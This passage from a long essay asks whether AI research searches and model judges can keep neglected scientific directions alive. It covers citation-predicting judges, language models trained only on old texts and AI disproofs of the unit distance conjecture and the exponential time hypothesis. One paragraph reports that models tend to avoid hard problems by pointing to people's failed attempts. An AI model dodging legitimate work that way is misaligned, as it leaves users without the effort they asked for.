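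Mule and colleagues had similar success with a much smaller model of eight billion parameters. They trained it on pairs from public leaderboards, and it reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

Models can also learn to predict citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. The best judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, and in 83.1% of pairs published in 2025, after the training period. It also reached 88.5% accuracy on ICLR review scores, which it had not trained on. These results are good evidence that the model learned what researchers value, but a judge that applies those preferences will tend to undervalue the directions researchers neglect.

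Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. Three other language models chose the trained generator's ideas over those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, though nobody carried out the ideas. As with training on experimental results, the generator may stop proposing directions that its judge undervalues.

The newest models are better judges even without special training. Bansal and colleagues asked five of them to predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). When a change improved a program's score by two standard deviations, the model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

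Bansal and colleagues describe this as systematic underestimation. But any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the largest successes, even one whose predictions are right on average. If y is the actual change and p such a forecaster's prediction, a line fitted to p as a function of y has the slope

Var(p) / Var(y) = R²

With an R² of 0.49, this forecaster would predict an improvement of only about one standard deviation for a change that brought two. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, too extreme. A judge with no prejudice against an exceptional idea can therefore give it a moderate score, because nothing known beforehand shows how good it is. A familiar method that reliably brings an improvement of 1.3 standard deviations would then rank above it.

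### Successes that came decades later

These judges predict success well over short periods. How much time did each test allow an idea to succeed?

| Test | Meaning of success | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Winning on more benchmarks | Until the experiments in the paper |
| Mule and colleagues | A higher leaderboard score | Until the reported result |
| Bansal and colleagues | Improving a program's score | One training run |
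| Tong and colleagues, 2025 papers | More citations | About 7 to 19 months |

By the first three standards, Widrow's attempts to train a second layer failed, and a judge that predicted this in 1963 would have been correct. Work in an abandoned field also scores poorly by the citation standard.

*SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer periods. Its 215,928 pairs include papers from as early as 2001, with citations counted up to 2025, and Nobel Prize-winning papers paired with other work by the same scientist. A small model trained on these pairs outperformed several larger ones. But the models had learned from text written after many of these successes, so they may have recognised a famous paper instead of predicting its success. In the citation pairs, both papers needed at least ten citations, which excludes papers that were rarely or never cited.

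"Sleeping beauties" are papers that researchers ignore for years and then cite heavily. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) gives two examples from statistics: the 1996 paper on the lasso, a method that selects the useful variables in a model, and the 1995 paper on the false discovery rate, which limits false alarms when researchers run many tests. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) reported that the citation models of the time could not predict delayed recognition, and that the most extreme cases often became important in a different discipline. Tong and colleagues list delayed impact among the limitations of their judge.

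A model judge can be accurate on average and still fail to recognize neglected work that later proves important. Suppose that in one pair of papers out of 100, the paper with fewer early citations turns out to be more important 30 years later. A judge that always chose the paper with more early citations would be right 99% of the time but would miss every such paper. A proper test would need pairs in which the paper with fewer early citations later proved more important, and a judge whose training data ended before that happened.

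## Language models trained only on old texts

A model would need training data that ended in 1970 to judge the research of that year without hindsight. Today's models learned from texts written after neural networks became dominant, and this hindsight affects both the descriptors they produce and the scores they give. Phrases such as "hidden layer" and "backpropagation" now appear in a great many documents, so a modern model has learned to represent them in detail. It would probably place a 1970 proposal for training several layers near today's deep learning papers, far from the single-layer perceptron. The training data of a model limited to literature up to 1970 would contain only a handful of such proposals, and the model might not separate them from other work on perceptrons.

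### Phlogiston, ether and hindsight

Economic historians face the same problem with older texts. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) measures how ideas passed between science and technology in about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. A modern model would place "phlogiston", the substance once thought to escape from burning materials, and "ether", the medium once thought to carry light, far from other scientific terms, although scientists of the time treated both as ordinary concepts. It might also miss that a "fire engine" was a steam engine.

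An archive that used such a model might mistakenly treat a phlogiston theory as an oddity and give it its own cell, although in 1770 the theory would have competed with other mainstream accounts of burning. If the model also scored the theories, it would probably give this one a low score because chemists later abandoned it.

Koschnick therefore started from MacBERTh, a model trained on historical English, and trained it further on the titles and patents. This reduces hindsight but doesn't remove it, because MacBERTh's training texts run to 1950 and about 30% date from after 1800. The extra training also covered the whole period at once, so the model's representation of a book from 1650 depends partly on books from the 1790s. The remaining hindsight is acceptable for tracing change over two centuries, but a historical replay needs a stricter cutoff date for training texts.

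Telling a modern model to ignore later events is no substitute for training one only on old texts. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

Hiding a theory's names is also not enough to stop a model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether, gave known results a new interpretation. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed every term, it was right about half the time, no better than chance. But it was still right every time on relativity, because it recognised the formula (1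 − v²)^(−1/2).

Lost hindsight does not explain all of that drop. Two of the five episodes were made up, so the model could not have known their outcomes from history, yet accuracy on them also fell, from 83% to 25% or 38% depending on how much other information the model received. The original terms evidently also helped the model understand the question.

### Three models with a cutoff date

The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on old texts. Michael Hla, who publishes as mhla, did this with GPT-1900. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) built Talkie, and in *Introducing talkie* they describe it as the largest such model they know of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM and, in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested all three models for knowledge of events before and after each model's cutoff date. The table gives results for the versions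 trained to answer questions. An answer counted if it included something correct and specific that was not already in the question. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens, to 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700 to 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
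| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, to 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column understates the leakage, because these models also fail to recall many events from before their cutoff dates. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough estimate of how much of later history leaked in: about 1.5% for GPT-1900, 3.0% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for Talkie. These estimates are probably still too low, because an event that leaked in through one stray document is harder to recall than one described in hundreds.

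A known leak in GPT-1900 supports this caution. On the page for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. If Luo and colleagues questioned a version built from the standard model, their test barely detected the leak.

Talkie's developers filtered its books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases with a program that detects sequences of words typical of later periods. Talkie still has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts, nearly 98% of which came from Harvard Library's books. An early version of their model still described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the *Journal of the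 House of Representatives*, which passed their filter because the catalogue dated the whole series to 1789, when it began.

Teaching a model to answer questions can also reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers during training, and a smaller version trained this way ended up writing in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. They built the answers in their training examples from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

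A second test of the boundary measures how much a description of an event surprises a model:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes)

Here P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description. For the base version of Talkie, surprise averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its 1930 cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. At these averages, a 100-byte description of a later event has about 47 more bits of surprise, so Talkie gives it a probability about 10¹⁴ times lower. Measuring surprise is a useful check on a whole corpus, but it can't rule out that a particular idea got in.

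### What the models did with new evidence

Hla gave GPT-1900 the kind of evidence that led to new physics. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model reads about experiments on the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies or radioactive decay, and has to explain why nineteenth-century physics cannot account for the results. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, brought its score on a physics evaluation to 0.58. A later version, v11, did better.

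The score measures how well the model explains a contradiction, which is easier than inventing the theory that resolves it. Hla also chose the training step at which the evaluation score peaked, so the score probably overstates the model's ability a little. And somebody who knew the outcome chose the experiments, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick these few anomalies out of many others that turned out not to matter.

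The dates of the training texts cause a further difficulty. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla based the physics reasoning models on a version that had received extra training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Max Planck had explained the radiation of hot bodies by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. The training texts of a model with a 1905 cutoff could therefore include Planck's explanation, but not Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, and according to its description, the model's knowledge covers Planck's early work but not the photon.

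Levine and colleagues suggest asking Talkie to arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine of 1936, but report no results. They tested whether models trained on texts from before 1931 could write Python programs after being shown a few examples. The models solved only very simple problems. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small success, but the model's training texts contained nothing about digital computers.

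TypewriterLM correctly answered 27.9% of the harder questions in a school science test, and GPT-1900 answered 23.9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Luo and colleagues did not test TypewriterLM on evidence for a later theory, and failing such a test would have meant little because the model does poorly even on school science.

### Three reasons for failure

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Success would be impressive if no later knowledge had leaked into the training data. Failure could have at least three explanations: the concept lay outside the model's conceptual space, the model was too small, or the evidence was missing.

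Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a "modern twin" that has the same design and used the same amount of computation in training, but was trained on web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription may explain some of the remaining gap. In another experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Transcription errors can therefore make a model trained on old texts perform like a smaller one.

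*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another way to separate the explanations, which is to give AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. The designer of such a world knows that the evidence is sufficient to find the law, whereas nobody can be sure of this for an undiscovered law of physics. The following comparisons combine these ideas:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
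|---|---|---|
| Concept outside the space | Give a dated model and its modern twin new problems that need the concept | The twin succeeds, and larger dated models still fail |
| Model too small | Train larger models on the same old texts | Success rises with size |
| Evidence missing | Add later observations, or use an artificial world with enough evidence | The same model now succeeds |

Researchers could also explain the concept to the dated model and ask it to work out the consequences. If it can, then it can represent the concept but has trouble proposing it. More than one explanation can be true at once, so a single failed attempt to come up with relativity would not be enough to tell which ones apply.

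### Exploring a space or changing it

Some researchers think larger models would not help. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) applies Boden's distinction to agents built on language models. It accepts that these agents combine ideas and explore conceptual spaces, and cites a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern. But it argues that agents cannot yet transform a space, because a language model predicts what people would be likely to write. Even when an agent builds new tools for itself, the same model designs them.

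Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related case in *LLMs can't jump*, summarised in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. The hard part was reaching the assumptions, because Newton's physics agreed with almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a hidden planet. A program that only reduces errors would have added the planet too. Einstein instead imagined how free fall would feel, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need a simulated world to do something similar.

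Besides prediction error, a program could use contradictions between accepted theories as a signal. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light, so in 1911 the two theories contradicted each other whatever the measurements showed. A program that looked for such contradictions would have had a reason to change one of the theories. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) also emphasizes contradiction. It argues that corrections can absorb small discrepancies, and that genuinely new assumptions become necessary when a theory can no longer keep its old rules.

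A mathematical version of the pessimistic argument appears in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). Let D be the training data, U the set of statements that do not appear in it and T the set of true statements. If f(s) is the probability that the model produces statement s, its expected chance of producing a new truth is

Σ f(s) · P(s is in T, given D) ≤ the largest P(s is in T, given D)

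where s runs over all the statements in U. The left side is a weighted average whose weights add up to at most 1, so it can't exceed its largest term. If no unseen statement has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being true, at most 0.1% of the model's output can be new truths on average. With further assumptions, including that true statements are extremely rare, the limit shrinks to roughly e^(−m), where m measures how rare they are.

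The inequality is correct, but it assumes that the data leave every unseen statement improbable. If the known facts imply a new statement, its probability is close to 1 and the limit does not restrict the model. The limit also applies only to what a model produces before its proposals are tested. A model that proposed the right idea once in 10,000 attempts would seem hopeless in conversation, but a search that could test each proposal with little effort would find the idea after about 10,000 tests.

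The same point weakens Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument. A language model gives some probability to every sequence of words, although common sampling methods cut off the least likely ones. Dropping a rule can take very few words. For example, "let the neuron's output vary smoothly" would have been enough to drop the on-off rule. Whether that counts as transforming a space or exploring a larger one depends on how the rules are described, as Bundy suggested in objecting to Boden. The success of a search depends on how often the model proposes such a change and whether anybody tests it.

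The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a similar argument about human scientists in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence of their day supported those theories about as well as the ones they accepted. Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concluded from this pattern that today's theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

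Some philosophers reply that one scientist's failure to think of a theory does not show that a whole community would fail too. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Others defend only the parts of a theory that later theories keep. In a later paper, *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science*, Stanford answered that professional careers, peer review and large grants have made scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives. The history of neural network funding fits that answer better than Devitt's reply.

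However, training multi-layer networks was not an unconceived alternative in 1970. Rosenblatt and others had proposed it but failed to find a workable method. Dated models offer a new way to study Stanford's question, since a model trained on everything a community wrote can combine ideas even if no single scientist had read them all. If the model proposed the later theory reasonably often, that theory could have been reached from the written record. Even with generous rules, an archive can't help with a theory that no generator proposes.

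### A replay for neural networks

The replay on handwritten digits used known error rates and cells chosen by hand. A replay of 1970 would test a learned descriptor without hindsight. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) offers a partial template, generating research questions from papers published before a cutoff and scoring them by what the field did in the next five years. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) compares theories with the results of 4,554 later papers. But a five-year window starting in 1970 would end long before backpropagation became known, and both methods limit the papers a system reads but leave later knowledge in the language model. The design proposed here uses a longer window and a language model trained only on old texts.

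The cutoff would be 31 December 1969. *Perceptrons* had appeared by then, but Linnainmaa's thesis and Werbos's work had not. The corpus should cover AI, psychology, neuroscience, signal engineering, statistics and numerical analysis, and include theses and technical reports. It should include other languages, unlike Talkie's mostly English corpus, because a later stage of the replay needs Linnainmaa's thesis, which was in Finnish. Each document should be dated by its own volume, to avoid the error that let a model with a 1913 cutoff learn about the Civil Rights Act. Librarians tend to digitise what later proved important, so the researchers would have to look deliberately for reports on projects that failed.

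The descriptor would come from a model trained only on this corpus. The model doesn't need to hold a conversation, so a small one like Koschnick's would do. The researchers would fix the length of its code in advance, train 20 copies from different random starting points and use each copy to divide the papers into 300 cells. Recent papers should count for more in training. *Chronologic* (2026) found that Talkie, which was trained on a century of texts, was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. A model that gave equal weight to papers from 1958 and 1969 could blend early enthusiasm for perceptrons with later doubt.

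To score quality, a judge trained on the same corpus would compare pairs of papers by how much progress they demonstrated on the problems AI researchers cared about at the time. A second run would instead use the citations each paper had received by the date of the decision. Later citations must not enter the score. Koschnick's measure of innovation also uses later information, since it divides a title's similarity to later titles by its similarity to earlier ones, so it could help assess the outcome but not choose what to keep.

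The archive would follow the ordinary MAP-Elites rule, with papers considered in order of publication. A second version would add a minimum score, and a third would keep the 300 highest-scoring papers. After 1969, the researchers would continue year by year to 1985, once with the original descriptor and once with a descriptor retrained each year on the literature up to that year. Comparing the two runs would show whether retraining erased a distinction the original descriptor had made.

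The replay also needs control directions, because otherwise an archive that kept everything would appear to succeed. Before running it, the researchers would choose 40 directions that had similar scores and numbers of papers in 1969 but never succeeded. Transferring memories between rats is one candidate. Most of the controls should be other approaches to machine learning, since almost any descriptor could distinguish neural networks from research on rats.

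Survival would mean that the archive held at least one paper on training several adjustable layers in every year up to 1985. Survival with at least 16 of the 20 descriptors would count in favour of the method, five or fewer would count against it, and anything in between would leave the question open. The controls would show how many neglected directions the archive keeps that never prove useful. Suppose that 10 of 500 neglected directions eventually prove useful and that the archive keeps eight of them. If it also keeps 20% of the other 490, about one in 13 of the neglected directions in the archive is useful. If it keeps 70%, the figure is one in 44, barely better than the one in 50 among the original 500.

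Running the same replay with a modern descriptor would measure the effect of hindsight directly:

| Dated descriptor | Modern descriptor | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the direction | Keeps it | The distinction was already available in 1970 |
| Loses it | Keeps it | Survival depended on hindsight |
| Keeps it | Loses it | The modern model lumps all early networks together |
| Loses it | Loses it | The score or the archive rule is probably at fault |

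This replay tests whether an archive would have selected the direction, but people would still have written all the papers. To test whether a search could have developed the direction, researchers would have a larger dated model propose changes to the stored methods, then run them with a program. Neural networks suit this test better than relativity because the experiments need few resources and their results do not depend on the date, so missing evidence can't explain a failure. A modern coding agent could spoil the test when translating the proposals into code. If asked to build a network of on-off units, it might replace them with smooth ones by default, and so supply the idea the search is supposed to find. The program should therefore carry out the proposed formulas exactly as written.

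A suitable model would have to be built first. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and Luo and colleagues list families of dated models, including small ones trained on newspapers, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, and yearly series that begin in 1999. None has a cutoff between 1963 and 1999, the period when neural networks twice went out of favour. Copyright is one likely reason. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because the American public domain ended there, and most of the papers needed for a model with a 1970 cutoff are still under copyright.

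## AI disproofs of conjectures that most experts believed

Researchers can test AI on open questions without training a model only on old texts, because nobody has hindsight about those questions yet. In 2026, AI systems disproved a famous conjecture in geometry and an assumption that computer scientists widely relied on, both of which most experts had believed. These results are the strongest evidence so far that AI can succeed in directions people neglect.

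### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at a squared distance of 1, eight at 5 (because 5 = 1² + 2²), 16 at 65 and 32 at 1,105. These distances come from multiplying the primes 5, 13 and 17, and each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. A large grid with √1,105 as its unit therefore has about 16n pairs. But each new prime also makes the distance longer, which requires a bigger grid, so the number of pairs grows only like

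n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that every other arrangement has the same limitation, so that no fixed δ above zero allows n^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n.

Mathematicians had good reasons to believe the conjecture. Nobody had improved significantly on the grid in almost 80 years, and OpenAI (2026) notes that a version of the conjecture had been proved for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. However, the best proven upper limit, of order n^(4/3), had not improved since 1984 and was far above what the grid achieves.

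In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with much larger number systems. In outline, the construction works as follows:

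1. Take a number system whose members form a grid in many dimensions. Each grid point is a list of f coordinates, and each coordinate is itself a point in a plane.
2. Find the "unit steps", which are moves between grid points that shift every coordinate by exactly one unit.
3. Keep the grid points whose coordinates all lie within a distance R of the centre. If a point's coordinates all lie within R − 1, every unit step from it leads to another point in the collection.
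4. Drop all the coordinates except one. The points now lie in a single plane, no two of them coincide, and any two that a unit step used to join are one unit apart.

The number of points n is at most Aᶠ, and twice the number of unit distances is at least Bᶠ, where A and B stay the same as f grows. If B is larger than A, the number of unit distances is at least

½ · Bᶠ ≥ ½ · n^(log B / log A)

and the exponent is above 1 by a fixed amount. The difficulty lies in finding ever larger number systems that keep B above A. Number theorists already had the tools to show that such systems exist. The simplified proof gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but Will Sawin of Princeton raised the margin to 0.014.

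### Why mathematicians had missed it

Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, thinks that belief in the conjecture held people back. In her contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, she writes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one as they later spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that mathematicians should perhaps play devil's advocate more often.

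Other contributors' recollections support her. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that finding the disproof required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory.

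Belief in the conjecture only partly explains why experts missed the disproof. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample using number systems and failed. He had thought of letting the systems grow without limit, but found that approach intimidating and hard to control. Sawin explains that early results would have been discouraging because, for any single number system, the natural method only reproduces Erdős's bound. Trying a second or third system would not have shown that an endless sequence of them could do better. MAP-Elites would have discarded each of these attempts, since at best they would have tied with the incumbent. Wood's claim is also impossible to test, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks easier than it was.

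Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that most of it went into looking for a counterexample. The model quickly tried a wide range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the important one. Scientific American adds that outside experts saw only an edited version of this reasoning, and that OpenAI had asked the model whether Erdős was right, which left both answers open.

### The exponential time hypothesis

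The next major disproof concerned 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", each with at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false values meets them all. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms replace the 2 with a smaller number, but the work still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this growth is unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time.

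In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both run in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, so this eventually falls below 2^(εn) for every positive ε. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

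"Eventually" means for formulas larger than any computer will ever handle. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that the proven bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods only above about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), a number with more than two billion digits. OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger formulas. The value of both algorithms lies in a proof about formulas far too large to test, so a search that scored algorithms by their speed on real formulas would have discarded them.

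Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems have no fast algorithm. According to NDTV, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. But Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) or less.

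In a 2019 essay, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known sceptic of ETH, still gave it a 70% chance of being true. He gave only 25% to the strong exponential time hypothesis, which says that for versions of the problem with longer conditions, no algorithm takes much less than 2ⁿ time. The strong version implies ETH, so the new algorithms refute both.

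Williams's doubts about the strong version were useful long before the disproof. In remarks reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he says that related problems had faster algorithms and he saw no reason why this one should be different. His attempts to refute the hypothesis failed badly, but he solved various other problems by studying the failures. He concluded that assuming the hypothesis was false gave him good ideas, whether or not it was actually false.

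The three researchers reacted in an interview that The Standard published. Williams felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised but said that the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear. Impagliazzo was less cheerful and would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking.

### How the companies ran the searches

OpenAI describes the model that produced the unit distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning system. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it found the proof in a single attempt. OpenAI later measured how the success rate on the problem changed with the amount of computing, but its account does not give the amount used in the original run.

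The companies have released less about the ETH searches. Geekweek reported that OpenAI had not disclosed its prompts, the model's design or the computing power it used. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who are organising a review of the proof, asked for all the raw data and that OpenAI agreed to publish it. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reported that Anthropic said its model found the core algorithm without human input.

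Two other searches show the methods in more detail. OpenAI published the prompt for one, in which a model proved a conjecture about graphs. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt's instructions were to use up to 64 agents in parallel, to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. Anthropic reports that its model, searching for a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After a staff member who was not a mathematician told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, with little further human input beyond encouragement. Its two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

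None of these accounts mentions a quality-diversity archive or a reward for variety. The searches relied on persistence and many attempts. The instruction not to dismiss an unsolved problem suggests that models absorb human pessimism. According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid hard problems by pointing to people's failed attempts. A short prompt may be enough to counteract this once someone has chosen the problem.

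The success rate of such searches is hard to estimate. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the paper on unit distances, notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on lists of problems, some of which the models solved. Wood points out that published successes leave out all the times an AI produced a false proof. An advisory panel set up by OpenAI has recommended that companies publish how they select their problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

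### Two disproofs on the same day

Anthropic and OpenAI both date their disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis to 16 October 2026. Impagliazzo told reporters that this came as a complete shock. Both proofs give an algorithm that counts solutions, with the same expression for the running time. Geekweek called the proofs almost identical, but their methods differ at least in part. Anthropic's algorithm turns the input formula into a network of tables, rewrites the links between them as sums of simpler pieces, merges groups of tables and repeats these steps on the smaller network. Majdoddin proves a limit on a broad class of algorithms that work this way, and finds that OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class.

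It is probably no coincidence that both companies attacked ETH, which was an obvious target because hundreds of papers relied on it. The shared date may be partly a coincidence, though both companies' models had only recently become good enough to try.

Models can therefore go against human consensus while agreeing closely with each other. Suppose that two companies each work through the same 100 neglected problems and each solve five. They may solve the same five if their models have the same strengths, but if their successes are independent, they will solve nearly ten between them on average (100 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.8). Each company goes equally far beyond human efforts in both cases, but together they solve almost twice as many problems in the second. The disproofs are thus compatible with the finding that research agents tend to propose similar ideas. Even if all the models were willing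 to contradict the experts, they could still all neglect the same direction.

### Checking a proof instead of keeping an idea

Multi-layer networks needed decades of support because the methods, data and computers that made them useful came later. The value of a finished proof can be clear within days, whatever experts thought of the idea beforehand. OpenAI says it had checked its disproof of ETH by the day after the model found it, using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean proof of the unit distance result that takes two earlier theorems as given. A separate version more than twice as long relies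 on the same two theorems.

Immediate checking removes most of the six survival conditions. Someone or something still has to propose the direction and develop it into a complete proof, but the direction doesn't have to win a cell in an archive and hold it for years with a poor score. If each independent attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. The search can discard every failure because the next attempt doesn't build on it.

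This works only when the whole path fits into one attempt. Suppose a discovery takes nine steps, each step succeeds 30% of the time, and partial progress earns no credit. An attempt that must get all nine right will succeed about once in 51,000 tries (0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002). A search that saved its progress after each step would need about 30 single-step tries (9/0.3). Within a long run, a model can save some progress itself by keeping a partial result and retrying the next step. Longer runs should therefore make more discoveries possible without an archive, but a direction that takes a research community decades would still need one.

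The unit distance proof also drew on work preserved in the mathematical literature. Number theorists had studied the necessary number systems for their own reasons, and others had used them to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. These communities preserved the ingredients without thinking of unit distances, much as engineers and psychologists preserved parts of neural network research. The model combined the ingredients and completed the argument. Bloom thinks the result shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but he notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

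Immediate checking also requires a statement precise enough to prove or disprove. In 1970, "networks with several trainable layers will be useful" was not that precise. Researchers could prove narrower claims about what such networks can compute, but those proofs did not show that anyone could train the networks.

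## Rules that could protect low-scoring directions, tested on the cases

Some directions, like multi-layer networks in 1970, have to survive years of poor scores. Researchers have proposed several rules that could protect such directions by changing how a search scores ideas, how it divides trials among them or which ideas it proposes. Nobody has tested these rules on the history of neural networks or translation, so how they would have performed there is a matter of judgement.

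### Why the steps to a discovery score badly

Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps leading to a discovery seldom resemble it. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when someone tries to pull them out. To escape, the person has to push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. A program that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject the push. Lehman and Stanley add that scores tend to be more misleading for more ambitious goals, and that it may be impossible to identify the right steps beforehand.

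Neural networks fit this description well. The steps towards them included a thesis on rounding errors, antennas that suppressed jamming and chips for video games, none of which would have scored well as an attempt to recognise photographs. But nearly all research is unlike any given future discovery, and most of it never leads to one. The argument is a good reason not to rely on a single score, but it gives no way to tell which low-scoring ideas to keep.

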